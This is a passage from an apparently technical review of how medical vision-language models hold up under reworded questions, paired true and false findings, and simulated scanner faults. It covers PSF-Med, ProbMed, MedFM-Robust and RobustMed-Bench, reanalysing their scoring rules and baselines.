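| Kimi K3, low reasoning | 6.8 | 3.1 | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning | 11.2 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, thinking off | 9.3 | 5.8 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, adaptive thinking | 7.9 | 7.6 | 13.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 8.9 | 3.8 | 17.7 | 9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, default | 5.2 | 11.8 | 16.2 | 11.1 |

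Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and letting Claude Opus 5 think before answering did not lower its overall rate of contradictory answers. GPT-5-mini did well, but it also decided which paraphrases were equivalent, so it may be more likely to give matching answers to those pairs.

### Flip rates by type of rewording

The paper sorts paraphrases into five types. The counts below are for the filtered benchmark, but the flip rates come from an analysis carried over from the earlier version.

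| Type of rewording | Paraphrases | Share of total | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, such as "enlarged heart" for "cardiomegaly" | 26,850 | 28.9% | 7.7% |
| Sentence structure | 22,048 | 23.7% | 8.3% |
| Negation pattern (framing of presence or absence) | 16,714 | 18.0% | 39.4% |
| Scope, such as adding "any" or "significant" | 14,853 | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| More or less specific wording | 12,391 | 13.3% | 7.2% |

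If these rates held for the filtered set, negation patterns would cause about half of all flips despite making up less than a fifth of the paraphrases. Faulty paraphrases are also most likely to reverse the correct answer when they use negation patterns. Sadanandan and Behzadan say they removed such reversals, and give "Is there X?" and "Can X be identified?" as a typical pair that remained. That pair contains no negation, so the label covers small changes in framing as well as real negatives.

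### Consistency without the image

To check whether consistent models were using the X-ray, Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced it with a blank image and counted how often the answer stayed the same. They also substituted another patient's X-ray and counted how often the answer changed. A model that relied on the question alone would keep every answer in both tests.

Both tests used 2,499 MIMIC-CXR questions about whether a finding was present. The filtered benchmark has only 956 such questions, so these results must also come from the earlier version. Using that version affects the flip rates but not the two image tests, which do not use paraphrases. The table also includes CheXagent, another chest X-ray model, and accuracy on the 1,842 questions with verified answers.

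| Model | Flip rate per question | Same answer with blank image | Different answer with swapped image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% | 71.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% | 74.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% | 68.4% |

MedGemma-27B contradicts itself about half as often as MedGemma-4B, but its answers appear to depend less on the X-ray. As further evidence, MedGemma-4B's flip rate on presence questions rose to 44.3% when the image was blank, while MedGemma-27B's rose only to 15.2%. The larger model therefore kept most of its consistency without an image.

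But these scores depend on how common the findings are, so they do not prove that MedGemma-27B ignores the X-ray. Suppose 11% of the X-rays show a finding, and a reader who always answers correctly when shown the X-ray answers "no" when the image is blank. This reader would give the same answer without the image 89% of the time and would change its answer after about 20% of swaps (2 × 0.11 × 0.89), which is close to MedGemma-27B's results. If half the X-rays showed the finding, the same reader would keep only 50% of its answers when the image was removed.

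A balanced test is therefore more informative. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used 98 MIMIC-CXR questions, about half with the answer "yes", to test MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Rad before and after using LoRA to make them more consistent. For LLaVA-Rad, 78 of the questions were usable. They labelled an answer "dangerous" if it stayed the same under every paraphrase and also when they removed the image. The last column is calculated from their counts.

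| Model | Flip rate per question | "Dangerous" answers | "Dangerous" share of consistent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, original | 42.9% | 25.5% | 45% |
| MedGemma-4B, LoRA on 5 layers | 20.4% | 58.2% | 73% |
| MedGemma-4B, LoRA on all 34 layers | 4.1% | 78.6% | 82% |
| LLaVA-Rad, original | 30.8% | 65.4% | 94% |
| LLaVA-Rad, LoRA | 21.8% | 56.4% | 72% |

Sadanandan and Behzadan report a correlation of −0.89 between the flip rate and the share of "dangerous" answers across these five models and two datasets. Part of this correlation follows from the definition of "dangerous", which includes only consistent answers, so a model that flips on 80% of questions can have at most 20% in that group. The last column removes this effect, and the pattern remains for MedGemma. As training made the model more consistent, a larger share of its consistent answers were ones it would have given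 without the image. LLaVA-Rad moved in the opposite direction, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

LLaVA-Rad's results on PadChest are the clearest example of misleading consistency. It gave contradictory answers on only 1.5% of 732 questions, but all its consistent answers stayed the same without the image. Its accuracy was 82.6%, only slightly above the 81% that a model would score by always answering "yes".

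Other PadChest figures from the same group should be read with more caution. *Consistent but Dangerous* reports 42.3% accuracy for the original MedGemma-4B on a set of 861 questions, while the later *Predictive Entropy* reports 78.7% for what appears to be the same model and set. The results differ possibly because the later study rescaled PadChest's 16-bit images before converting them to the 8-bit format the model expects, a step the earlier study does not mention. If so, the earlier test may have measured MedGemma's response to badly converted images.

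Some evidence also suggests that a model can both use the image and answer consistently. Sadanandan and Behzadan examined attention, which measures how strongly the model weights each part of its input, on 200 PadChest samples in which radiologists had marked the finding with a box. On average, 14.2% of the box received high attention when the answer was stable, compared with 8.4% when it flipped. They acknowledge that attention is an imperfect guide to what determines an answer, but this result suggests that some flips happen when the model fails to use the relevant part of the X-ray.

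### Why a rewording can change the answer

When MedGemma answers a yes-or-no question, it calculates a raw score for each of the two words. The difference between them is the margin:

margin = score("yes") − score("no")

The answer is "yes" if the margin is positive and "no" if it is negative. A rewording that lowers the margin by one point will flip the answer if the margin starts at 0.5, but not if it starts at 5.

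Sadanandan and Behzadan tested this on PadChest with a fine-tuned MedGemma-4B. They measured the model's uncertainty about the original question, which for two possible answers depends only on how close the margin is to zero. Given one question whose answer flipped and one whose answer did not, the model was more uncertain about the first roughly 82% of the time. When the model answered only the 80% of questions on which it was most certain, its error rate fell from 8.6% to 3.3% and its flip rate fell to 5.7%. But this screening would miss many of the "dangerous" answers, because the model tends to be confident in them.

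To find out what moves the margin, they examined MedGemma-4B's internal activations, the lists of numbers that its layers pass forward. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks such a list into a small number of components called features:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the model's activation at one position in the text, each d is a feature's fixed direction, and each f is that feature's strength. The autoencoder has 16,384 features, but only about 77 are active at a time. It is therefore easier to see what changed between two wordings by comparing their features than by comparing the original activations, in which almost every number changes.

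A sparse autoencoder is only useful on the model it was trained for, or a close relative. *PSF-Med* incorrectly states both that MedGemma-4B is built on Gemma 2 and that the autoencoder was trained on Gemma 2. Google's model card describes MedGemma as a collection of Gemma 3 variants. The paper's appendix identifies the autoencoder as Gemma Scope 2, which Google trained on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, according to its documentation (*gemma scope 2 4b it*). The "2" refers to the tool's second release. Google DeepMind (2024) built the first release for Gemma 2, which may explain the confusion.

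The error therefore seems to be in the description, not the analysis. The autoencoder also leaves only 0.54% of the variation in MedGemma's activations unexplained, which would be unlikely if it were mismatched.

### Feature 3818 and the effect of removing it

Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 clear flips by MedGemma-4B and compared the features active at layer 17, halfway through the language model. Feature 3818 often changed sharply between the two wordings. In an example from their study of LoRA, the feature was inactive for "Is there pleural effusion?", which the model answered with a firm "yes" (margin 8.75). The feature's strength was 268 for "Is pleural fluid present?", which the model answered with a weak "no" (margin −0.625).

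This does not show that the feature caused the flip, so they used a method called causal patching. They ran the model on the paraphrase, subtracted the change in Feature 3818 from its activation, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation:

x_patched = x_paraphrase − (f_paraphrase − f_original) × d

In the pleural effusion case, the patch raised the margin from −0.625 to 2.0, which restored the answer "yes". This recovered 2.625 of the 9.375 points lost, or 28%. Across all 158 flips in *PSF-Med*, the patch recovered an average of 44.8% and restored the original answer in 23 cases (15%). Feature 3818 therefore contributes to many flips, but removing its effect is usually not enough to reverse them.

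It is less clear what the feature represents. According to *PSF-Med*, it responds to formal wording and makes the model more reluctant to answer "yes". The paper lists strengths of 302 to 386 for "Is there evidence of X?" and 0 to 50 for "Does this show X?". The LoRA study reports a strength of 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and zero for the more formal "Can you exclude pneumothorax?", and concludes that the feature separates questions about presence from questions about exclusion. Neither account explains the pleural effusion case, in which both questions are fairly formal and ask about presence.

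Changing a feature can be useful even when its interpretation is unsettled. Sadanandan and Behzadan set Feature 3818 to zero for every input, which they call clamping, and compared this with rewriting questions into a standard form, "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", before giving them to the model. The comparison used 4,407 questions from MIMIC-CXR.

| Method | Flip rate per question | Accuracy | Same answer with blank image | Different answer with swapped image |
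|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.6% | 78.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| Clamping | 10.8% | 76.9% | 63.1% | 32.4% |
| Standard wording | 12.4% | 77.6% | 65.9% | 30.2% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% | 62.4% | 33.1% |

Clamping reduced the flip rate by 4.8 percentage points, a relative reduction of 31%, and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. If both figures apply to all 4,407 questions, about 210 fewer questions received contradictory answers and about 57 more received wrong ones. Unlike the consistency training in *Consistent but Dangerous*, clamping also made the answers depend slightly more on the image. Clamping a different feature of similar strength left the flip rate almost unchanged at 15.4%, so the effect is specific to Feature 3818. On PadChest, clamping lowered the flip rate from 42.4% to 33.8%, a smaller relative reduction of 20%.

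Rewriting questions into standard wording should have prevented more flips than it did. Two questions rewritten into the same sentence give the model identical input, so with the settings used here it should give identical answers. The remaining flips must come mostly from questions that the rewriting software failed to recognize or matched to different findings. The software's dictionary covered only 14 findings, and the software left 12% of questions unchanged. A larger dictionary might prevent more flips without changing the model.

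Fine-tuning produced a larger reduction than either method, though on a much smaller test. Using the loss that rewarded both consistency and correct answers, Sadanandan and Behzadan lowered MedGemma-4B's flip rate from 14.6% to 4.4% on 158 MIMIC-CXR questions, while accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%. They had applied LoRA to layers 15 to 19 because Feature 3818 is at layer 17. But when they compared different layers, training layers 0 to 10, which don't include the feature, reduced changes in the margin more (86%) than training layers 15 to 19 (80%).

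## Questions paired with false findings, the ProbMed benchmark

ProbMed tests whether a VLM that confirms a true finding in an image will also reject a false one. Yan and colleagues, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Carnegie Mellon University, released the benchmark in 2024 and published the final version of its paper, *Worse than Random?*, in July 2025. Each of the 12 models they tested scored at least 20 points lower when it had to answer both questions in a pair correctly. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these results are historical. Much of the drop follows from the scoring rule. The paper's title compares the models with random guessing, but that comparison relies on baselines that appear to be too high.

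### How the pairs are made

The 6,303 images are X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans of the abdomen, brain, chest and spine, and about half are chest X-rays. Most of the images (4,543) come from MedICaT, a collection of figures and captions from open-access biomedical papers. The other 1,760 come from ChestX-ray14, a set of chest X-rays with disease labels.

GPT-4 extracted the findings and their positions from each MedICaT caption. For ChestX-ray14, software converted the boxes around findings into phrases such as "lower left". Yan and colleagues used these records to generate 57,132 yes-or-no questions in five categories. The table shows sample questions for a brain CT whose caption describes an expansive lesion in the right temporal lobe.

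| Category | True question (answer "yes") | False counterpart (answer "no") |
|---|---|---|
| Modality | "Is this a CT Scan?" | "Is this an MRI?" |
| Organ | "Does this show a Brain?" | "Does this show an Abdomen?" |
| Abnormality | "Does this CT scan show any abnormality of the brain?" | none |
| Condition/finding | "Is an expansive lesion present in the given brain CT scan?" | "Is leptomeningeal and gyral calcification present in the given brain CT scan?" |
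| Position | "is an expansive lesion present in the right temporal lobe?" | the same question about the right thalamus |

The false items are random picks, such as another organ or a finding that the image's record does not list. A normal image has no true finding to ask about, so it gets one question about a false finding and none about position.

A medical postdoc and a medical graduate student checked 100 of the image records and the 1,090 questions generated from them. They judged 94% of the records and 97.79% of the questions correct. Excluding the roughly 24 faulty questions changed GPT-4o's score on the sample only from 55.63% to 55.59%.

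The paper does not specify whether the reviewers worked from the images or only from the captions. This matters because a caption may omit findings that the image shows. If a randomly chosen "false" finding is visible in the image, a model that correctly answers "yes" is marked wrong. Finding names also come from free text, so a false item could overlap with a true one, as "mass" would with "expansive lesion".

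### Scores for models from 2023 and 2024

Yan and colleagues also applied the method to VQA-RAD. Medical experts wrote a counterpart with the answer "no" for each of 118 test questions with the answer "yes". Many of these counterparts negate the original, so a model that answers "yes" to both contradicts itself. ProbMed's pairs are harder because the model needs the image to know that the second answer is "no". For example, a brain can have both a lesion and a calcification.

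The table covers the six medical models and GPT-4o. Like LLaVA-Med, BiomedGPT and Med-Flamingo are general-purpose designs adapted for medicine. "Single" is the average accuracy on individual questions, and "pairs" is the accuracy when both answers must be right. Scores are percentages and drops are percentage points.

| Model | VQA-RAD, single | VQA-RAD, pairs | Drop | ProbMed, single | ProbMed, pairs | Drop |
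|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med v1 | 43.22 | 3.38 | 39.8 | 52.26 | 17.90 | 34.4 |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 48.30 | 15.25 | 33.1 | 68.41 | 40.19 | 28.2 |
| CheXagent | 55.50 | 21.18 | 34.3 | 58.70 | 30.61 | 28.1 |
| BiomedGPT | 56.35 | 17.79 | 38.6 | 60.14 | 33.34 | 26.8 |
| Med-Flamingo | 61.01 | 25.42 | 35.6 | 64.13 | 35.66 | 28.5 |
| RadFM | 67.79 | 38.98 | 28.8 | 67.70 | 41.00 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.91 | 55.08 | 14.8 | 76.31 | 55.60 | 20.7 |

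LLaVA-Med's single-question scores on VQA-RAD are far below the 84.2% that Li and colleagues reported after fine-tuning on that dataset, so Yan and colleagues probably tested the general versions of the model.

Older accounts of ProbMed give larger drops. VentureBeat's *Embarrassingly simple probe finds AI in medical image diagnosis worse than random* reported an average of 42%, and the project page for *Worse than Random?* still gives 37.09% for ProbMed, while the final paper gives 27.78 points. A change of baseline probably explains much of the difference. The baseline in the team's code repository, eric-ai-lab's *ProbMed*, counts only the questions about true findings. A model that always says "yes" scores 100% on those questions and 0% on the pairs. The final paper's baseline averages the questions about true and false findings, so the same model would fall from 50% to 0%.

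The leaderboard in eric-ai-lab's repository lists no model newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and neither it nor the original paper shows how today's strongest models would do. Researchers have kept using the dataset to evaluate new methods. *MedMax* (2024) includes it in a set of biomedical tests, and *AMANDA* (2025) uses a sample of 1,500 questions.

*MedHallTune* (2025), a different test of false medical content, reports separate scores for items labelled P and N, which appear to stand for positive and negative. GPT-4o's clinical accuracy score is 6.52 on the P items and 5.01 on the N items, while GPT-5's is 6.48 and 5.75. The newer model's gap is about half as large.

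### How much of the drop comes from the scoring rule

The single and pair scores in the table come from the same answers, so the drop between them depends only on how often a model gets exactly one question in a pair right. It is not a robustness gap in the usual sense, because the images and questions are the same for both scores.

Suppose a model gets both questions right in a share b of the pairs and exactly one right in a share o. Its average accuracy a and pair accuracy p are then:

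a = b + o/2

p = b

The drop, a − p, is therefore o/2. Since b and o together can't exceed 1, the pair accuracy must lie within these limits:

max(0, 2a − 1) ≤ p ≤ a

A model reaches the upper limit if it gets both questions right or both wrong in every pair. If its average accuracy is at least 50%, it reaches the lower limit when it never gets both questions in a pair wrong.

If a model with average accuracy a is equally accurate on true and false findings and its errors are independent, its pair accuracy is a², which lies between these limits. Pair accuracy would be 9 points below average accuracy for a model that averages 90%, and 21 points below for one that averages 70%, even though neither has any special difficulty with false findings. The table compares this prediction with the results on the 118 VQA-RAD pairs, in percent.

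| Model | Average accuracy (a) | Lowest possible pair accuracy | Pair accuracy if errors are independent (a²) | Actual pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med v1 | 43.2 | 0 | 18.7 | 3.4 |
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 48.3 | 0 | 23.3 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 39.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 |

GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by less than the 21 points expected if its errors were independent. Its percentages correspond to 65 pairs with both answers right, 35 with one right and 18 with neither. Its correct answers tended to occur in the same pairs, probably because some images or topics were easier for it than others. The size of the drop is therefore no evidence that false findings are a special weakness of GPT-4o.

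LLaVA-Med v1, by contrast, got both answers right in 4 pairs, one right in 94 and neither in 20. Independent errors would explain about 24.5 points of the drop from its single-question accuracy to its pair accuracy. The other 15 or so points were most likely lost because the model tended to give the same answer to both questions. A model that always answers "yes", or always answers "no", scores 50% on single questions but 0% on pairs.

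GPT-4V, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-4o, seems to have leaned towards answering "no". The project page for *Worse than Random?* lists older accuracy drops measured from a baseline of only the true questions, which lets us separate results for true and false questions. If the pair scores stayed the same between versions, GPT-4V correctly answered 48 of the 118 true questions and 90 of the false ones, while GPT-4o was more balanced, with 88 and 77.

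The clearest case of yes-bias in ProbMed is LLaVA-v1, the general-purpose model. On questions about the position of findings in chest X-rays, it scored 50.05% on single questions and 0.11% on pairs. Those scores are consistent with a preference for either answer, but its score on the findings themselves points to "yes". About 31% of the chest X-rays appear to be normal, and a model that always said "no" would pass the single findings question on all of them. LLaVA-v1 passed only 0.12% of the chest X-rays in this category, so it must have said "yes" almost every time. LLaVA-v1 had no medical training, so a surplus of positive findings in medical captions can't be the only source of such a bias.

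LLaVA-Med v1.5 probably had the opposite bias, toward "no", on the same findings questions. It scored 62.70% on single questions and 31.82% on pairs, close to the 66% and 31% that a model would get by always answering "no". In McLaughlin and colleagues' pneumonia test, changing the wording of the question reversed this version's answer for every X-ray, so the direction of its bias may depend on phrasing.

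Some low scores may also reflect the format of the answers. The code in eric-ai-lab's repository gives credit for a "yes" only if the response contains the capitalized word "Yes" or consists of "yes" alone. A model that replied "The image shows a pleural effusion" to a question about pleural effusion would get no credit. But the code counts any response containing the letters "No" as a "no", including one that begins with "Normal".

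In ProbMed, a category can also require more than two correct answers. One sample X-ray in the paper shows atelectasis, infiltration and pneumonia. The code gives credit for the findings category only if the model confirms all three findings and rejects all three false counterparts. A model with 80% accuracy and independent errors would pass an image with one finding 64% of the time, but an image with three only 26%. The preprint of *Worse than Random?* also describes this all-or-nothing rule, but the conference version describes an average over the pairs for each image.

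### Whether the models were worse than random

The paper's title refers to the more specialized categories, especially findings and their positions. The table gives the scores by category and the paper's figures for random guessing. The third column shows the highest score that coin-flipping could reach on average, calculated from the benchmark's design. All figures are percentages.

| Category | Guessing, as stated | Guessing, upper limit | LLaVA-Med v1 | LLaVA-Med v1.5 | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
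|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | 25.00 | 25 | 5.72 | 56.14 | 92.51 | 97.03 |
| Organ | 25.00 | 25 | 34.36 | 67.96 | 71.73 | 68.13 |
| Abnormality | 50.00 | 50 | 38.30 | 49.12 | 53.30 | 61.79 |
| Condition/finding | 35.67 | 29.5 | 20.79 | 21.91 | 35.19 | 29.30 |
| Position | 36.48 | 25 | 5.22 | 11.65 | 22.40 | 24.06 |

The stated baselines for the last two categories appear to be too high. Every position score requires at least one complete pair, and two coin flips are both right only 25% of the time. For findings, guessing does better on normal images, which have only one question. If the roughly 2,250 abnormality questions are split evenly between normal and abnormal images, about 1,125 of the 6,303 images are normal. Coin-flipping would then pass at most 29.5% of images:

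(1,125 × 50% + 5,178 × 25%) / 6,303 ≈ 29.5%

Under the all-or-nothing rule the figure would be lower still, because many images have several findings.

Given these limits, GPT-4o is roughly level with guessing in both categories if the paper averaged the pairs, and probably above it if the paper used the all-or-nothing rule. GPT-4V is clearly above guessing on findings. The single-question scores are consistent with this, since GPT-4o answered 59.95% of position questions on chest X-rays correctly, when guessing would give 50%. "Worse than random" therefore overstates how badly the best models did, though a score barely above guessing is still very poor for a medical task.

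The description fits LLaVA-Med better, but still needs qualification. On positions in chest X-rays, version 1.5 scored 54.22% on single questions, slightly better than random guessing, and 9.78% on pairs. It did worse than random guessing on pairs because it so often gave both questions the same answer.

Version 1.5's overall score was more than double that of version 1 (40.19% against 17.90%), but nearly all the gain came from naming the type of scan and the organ. Its score on findings rose by about one point.

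CheXagent, which had trained only on chest X-rays, scored highest of the 12 models on findings in chest X-rays, at 42.75%. Yan and colleagues also report that its accuracy on findings was 3 points higher in chest MRI than in MRI of other organs, and conclude that its expertise transferred to a new type of scan. This is weak evidence, because ProbMed has only 40 chest MRI images and 3 points is about one image.

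### False findings accepted and true findings denied

A model can fail a pair by accepting a false finding, denying a true one or declining to answer. Accepting a false finding may lead to unnecessary tests or treatment, while denying a true one may delay care.

Yan and colleagues counted these errors for GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro in stages. They scored the abnormality question only on images for which the model had identified the scan type and organ, findings only where the abnormality answer was also right, and positions only where the findings were right too. The results therefore describe the images each model handled best.

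GPT-4V passed 36.90% of these images on findings. About 52% of its errors came from denying true findings, 42% from accepting false ones and 6% from refusing to answer. Gemini Pro passed 39.97%, and about 60% of its errors came from accepting false findings. It did worse on positions, where it passed only 26.40% and about 77% of its errors came from accepting a false location. GPT-4V's published figures for positions are identical to Gemini Pro's for findings, which is probably a misprint, so the two models can't be compared on positions.

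GPT-4V refused more often on the abnormality question, where refusals made up about a third of its errors. Every question has a definite "yes" or "no" in the answer key, so the benchmark counts a refusal as a wrong answer, even if the model declined because it was unsure.

### What image descriptions add

To find out why the open models did poorly, Yan and colleagues gave them the question along with a written description of the image, which either the model itself or GPT-4o had written beforehand. GPT-4o's descriptions raised the five open models' scores by an average of 9.44 points, and the researchers concluded that poor visual understanding is a main cause of the models' failures.

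Results with the models' own descriptions complicate this conclusion. These descriptions raised scores by an average of 6.51 points, and LLaVA-Med v1.5 went from 40.19% to 54.55%, almost matching GPT-4o's 55.60% without a description. A model's own description adds no visual information, so the gain must come from better use of the information the model already had, or from a change in how it answers, such as a weaker bias toward "yes" or "no". By these averages, GPT-4o's better visual perception added only about 3 points more.

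GPT-4o's descriptions could also offer limited help with diagnosis, since GPT-4o passed only 29.30% of images on findings. It was much better at recognizing the type of scan and the organ, and those two categories carry nearly half the weight in the overall score. Part of the 9.44-point gain may therefore come from telling a model the scan type and organ, such as a CT scan of the brain. GPT-4o's own score fell by 3.55 points when it wrote a description first.

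## Simulated image faults, MedFM-Robust and RobustMed-Bench

RoMed, PSF-Med and ProbMed mainly vary the question, whereas MedFM-Robust (May 2026) and RobustMed-Bench (December 2025) degrade the image by simulating the faults that scanners and moving patients produce. In MedFM-Robust, LLaVA-Med lost fewer than 8 points on medical questions, while Google's Gemini-2.5-flash lost 36.1. In RobustMed-Bench's main comparison, however, the general-purpose model GPT-5-mini lost the least. The two studies differ in their models, questions and faults. Results from a third benchmark also suggest that Gemini's large loss is at least partly due to how MedFM-Robust tested it.

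### The 40 faults in MedFM-Robust

Cui and colleagues wrote software for 40 faults, 12 of which can affect any image. Three of these add noise, such as random grain or isolated black and white pixels. Six lower the quality in other ways: two kinds of blur, changes in brightness and contrast, JPEG compression and pixelation. The last three rotate, rescale or shift the image. The other 28 faults imitate problems of particular imaging methods, for example:

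| Imaging method | Simulated faults |
|---|---|
| CT | Streaks from metal, false darkening toward the centre of the body |
| MRI | Uneven brightness, ghost copies of structures |
| Ultrasound | Shadows behind dense structures, repeated echoes |
| X-ray | Scattered radiation, wrong exposure, grid lines |
| Pathology slides | Variations in stain colour |
| Endoscopy | Reflections, bubbles |
| OCT (scans of the retina made with light) | Shadows, blinks, poor focus |

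On their project page, Cui and colleagues also list haze in angiograms, which are images of blood vessels.

The VLMs had to answer multiple-choice questions from OmniMedVQA, write captions, and draw a box around a finding (visual grounding). The tests used samples of 500 items. A score near 50% on 500 questions has a margin of error of about 4 points. Comparing results on the same questions before and after adding a fault is more precise, but OmniMedVQA covers 12 imaging types, so the result for a fault that affects only one type may be based on a few dozen questions.

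### How structural similarity sets the severity

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small matching regions of two images. For a region x of the original and the same region y of the degraded image, the standard formula is:

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average brightness of a region, σ² is the variance of its pixels, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two images' pixels in that region, which is high when the same pixels are bright in both. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the formula stable in dark or uniform regions. The score for the whole image is the average over all regions.

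For each fault, the software searches for a strength that puts the SSIM in the range for the chosen severity level. It tries a middle strength, measures the SSIM, and then searches the stronger or weaker half of the remaining strengths, depending on the result. It stops after a fixed number of tries because some faults never reach the harshest level, an SSIM of 0.50 to 0.59.

A rough calculation shows why. If a region has an average brightness of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255, brightening every pixel by 50 lowers its SSIM only to about 0.92, which is within the mildest level. Brightening alone cannot lower it to 0.55, because the average would have to rise above 330. But in a smooth region whose pixels vary by about 5 brightness levels, random grain of about 9 brightness levels is enough to reach 0.55. A small rotation can also lower the SSIM sharply because the pixels no longer line up, although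 it removes almost no medical information. Two faults at the same severity level can therefore differ greatly in how much they hinder a diagnosis.

*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) used radiologists' judgement instead. Three radiologists looked at each type of fault at increasing strengths and marked the point at which the diagnostic features were still intact and the point at which diagnosis was difficult but possible. They then reviewed the degraded images alongside the questions and discarded about 8% of the pairs, either because the fault had destroyed the evidence or because the text gave away the answer. The original answer key should therefore remain valid even at the harsher level, which SSIM can't guarantee. The final benchmark has 24,894 questions.

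### Question-answering results for LLaVA-Med and four other models

The table shows the results on multiple-choice questions. None of the models was trained further for this test. Cui and colleagues show the missing scores only in a bar chart, but they state limits on the losses in the text.

| Model | Original accuracy | Degraded accuracy | Absolute drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
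| Gemini-2.5-flash | 67.0% | 30.9% | 36.1 | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | about 44% | about 6 | 12% |
| MedGemma | – | – | 3.1 | under 20% |
| MedGemma-1.5 | – | – | under 8 | under 20% |
| LLaVA-Med | – | – | under 8 | under 20% |

The small drops for the medical models are weak evidence of robustness, because a low original score cannot fall far. The score of a model that ignored the image would not fall at all. When Hu and colleagues introduced OmniMedVQA, they found that medical models did worse on it than general-purpose ones, and *MedMO* reports 44.3% for LLaVA-Med on the full set.

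The losses look larger as a share of each model's lead over guessing. If every question had four options, guessing would score 25%, and GPT-4o-mini would have lost about 24% of its lead. If LLaVA-Med started at 44.3%, a drop of 8 points would be 41% of its lead. The true shares would be larger because some questions have fewer options. Gemini still did worst by this measure, losing 86% of its lead.

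### Whether Gemini's drop is real

Poor images alone are unlikely to explain Gemini's result, since GPT-4o-mini faced the same faults and lost only about 6 points. *MedQ-Deg* also tested both models and took many of its questions from OmniMedVQA. There, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 67.4% on the original images, almost the same as in MedFM-Robust. It scored 67.2% at the milder severity and 62.0% at the harsher one, which is 5.4 points below its score on the original images. When Liu and colleagues averaged over six task types and both severities, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-4o-mini each lost 2.9 points.

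Missing answers could produce a drop as large as the one in MedFM-Robust. The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it matches the key, so a refusal, an empty reply or a reply in the wrong format is an error. If Gemini was still 67.0% accurate whenever it answered, a score of 30.9% would mean it gave no usable answer to 54% of the degraded questions. It might have declined to interpret poor images, which is sometimes the right response. Gemini-2.5-flash can also reason at length before it answers, so a strict limit on reply length could have cut off the answer. Cui and colleagues do not report how many replies were refusals or unreadable, so neither explanation can be confirmed.

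The paper's results for individual faults also fit poorly with a 36-point loss. The most damaging faults for question answering were motion blur and Gaussian blur, which each lowered scores by around 8 points. But Gemini, GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma together lost about 45 points, an average of 9 points across all five models even if the other two lost nothing. The average loss over all faults can't exceed the loss from the worst one. The results for individual faults may leave out Gemini, or the scores for each model may come from a harsher severity level.

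### Captions and the location of findings

Captions seemed to be the most robust output. Cui and colleagues scored them mainly with BLEU, a 0-to-1 measure of how many words and short phrases a caption shares with a reference caption. No model's score fell by more than 0.02, and MedGemma's fell by 0.013.

BLEU can miss serious medical errors, though. If the reference is "CT scan showing a mass in the left lung" and the model writes "right" instead of "left", eight of the nine words still match. A model could also keep much of its score by writing a typical caption for the type of scan. The stable scores therefore don't show that the captions remained medically correct.

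Models lost far more accuracy when they had to locate findings. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 65.4% to 22.3%, and MedGemma-1.5's from 69.2% to 29.0%. Cui and colleagues had fine-tuned the medical models for this task with LoRA. The general-purpose models, which had no such training, scored only 0% to 10% on the original images, so their results are a poor measure of robustness.

A box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the reference box is at least 0.5. The IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by one third of its width has an IoU of exactly 0.5, so any larger shift makes the answer wrong. Some of the loss may therefore come from slightly inaccurate boxes rather than missed findings.

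When a fault rotates, rescales or shifts the image, the reference box has to move with the finding, and the paper does not mention adjusting it. Unadjusted boxes could not explain all the losses, however, because the two most damaging faults, compression (32.9 points) and Gaussian noise (32.6 points), leave the finding where it was.

Cui and colleagues conclude that LoRA makes models more fragile than full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights. Their direct evidence comes from two segmentation models, which outline structures in an image rather than answer questions. Under the simulated faults, these models lost an average of 0.048 IoU after LoRA and 0.025 after full fine-tuning. The team did not make this comparison for VLMs. MedGemma's large loss could come from LoRA, from the strict scoring of boxes, or from the greater visual detail the task requires.

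### The faults and typing errors in RobustMed-Bench

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Perceive and Calibrate*, built RobustMed-Bench from 1,500 SLAKE questions and 2,681 multiple-choice questions from OmniMedVQA. It has fewer image faults than MedFM-Robust, but each one imitates a specific problem in how scanners produce images:

- **Sparse-view CT:** A CT scanner calculates each slice from X-ray measurements taken at many angles. Using fewer angles makes the scan faster but leaves regular stripes in the image.
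- **Low-dose CT:** Less radiation is safer for the patient but produces a grainier image.
- **MRI motion:** An MRI scan is slow, so a patient who moves leaves blurred ghost copies of structures.
- **MRI banding:** Radio interference adds a regular pattern of stripes.
- **MRI aliasing:** If the scanned area is smaller than the body part, the parts outside it fold over and appear on top of the image.
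- **X-ray movement:** Movement or heavy breathing adds streaks and reduces contrast.

The benchmark also includes five kinds of faulty text. Four are typing errors (added, missing, swapped and replaced letters), and the fifth is an unrelated sentence next to the question, such as a remark about the Pacific Ocean. Xu and colleagues do not describe checking whether the typing errors preserve the meaning. They usually would, but a missing letter can turn "atypical" into "typical".

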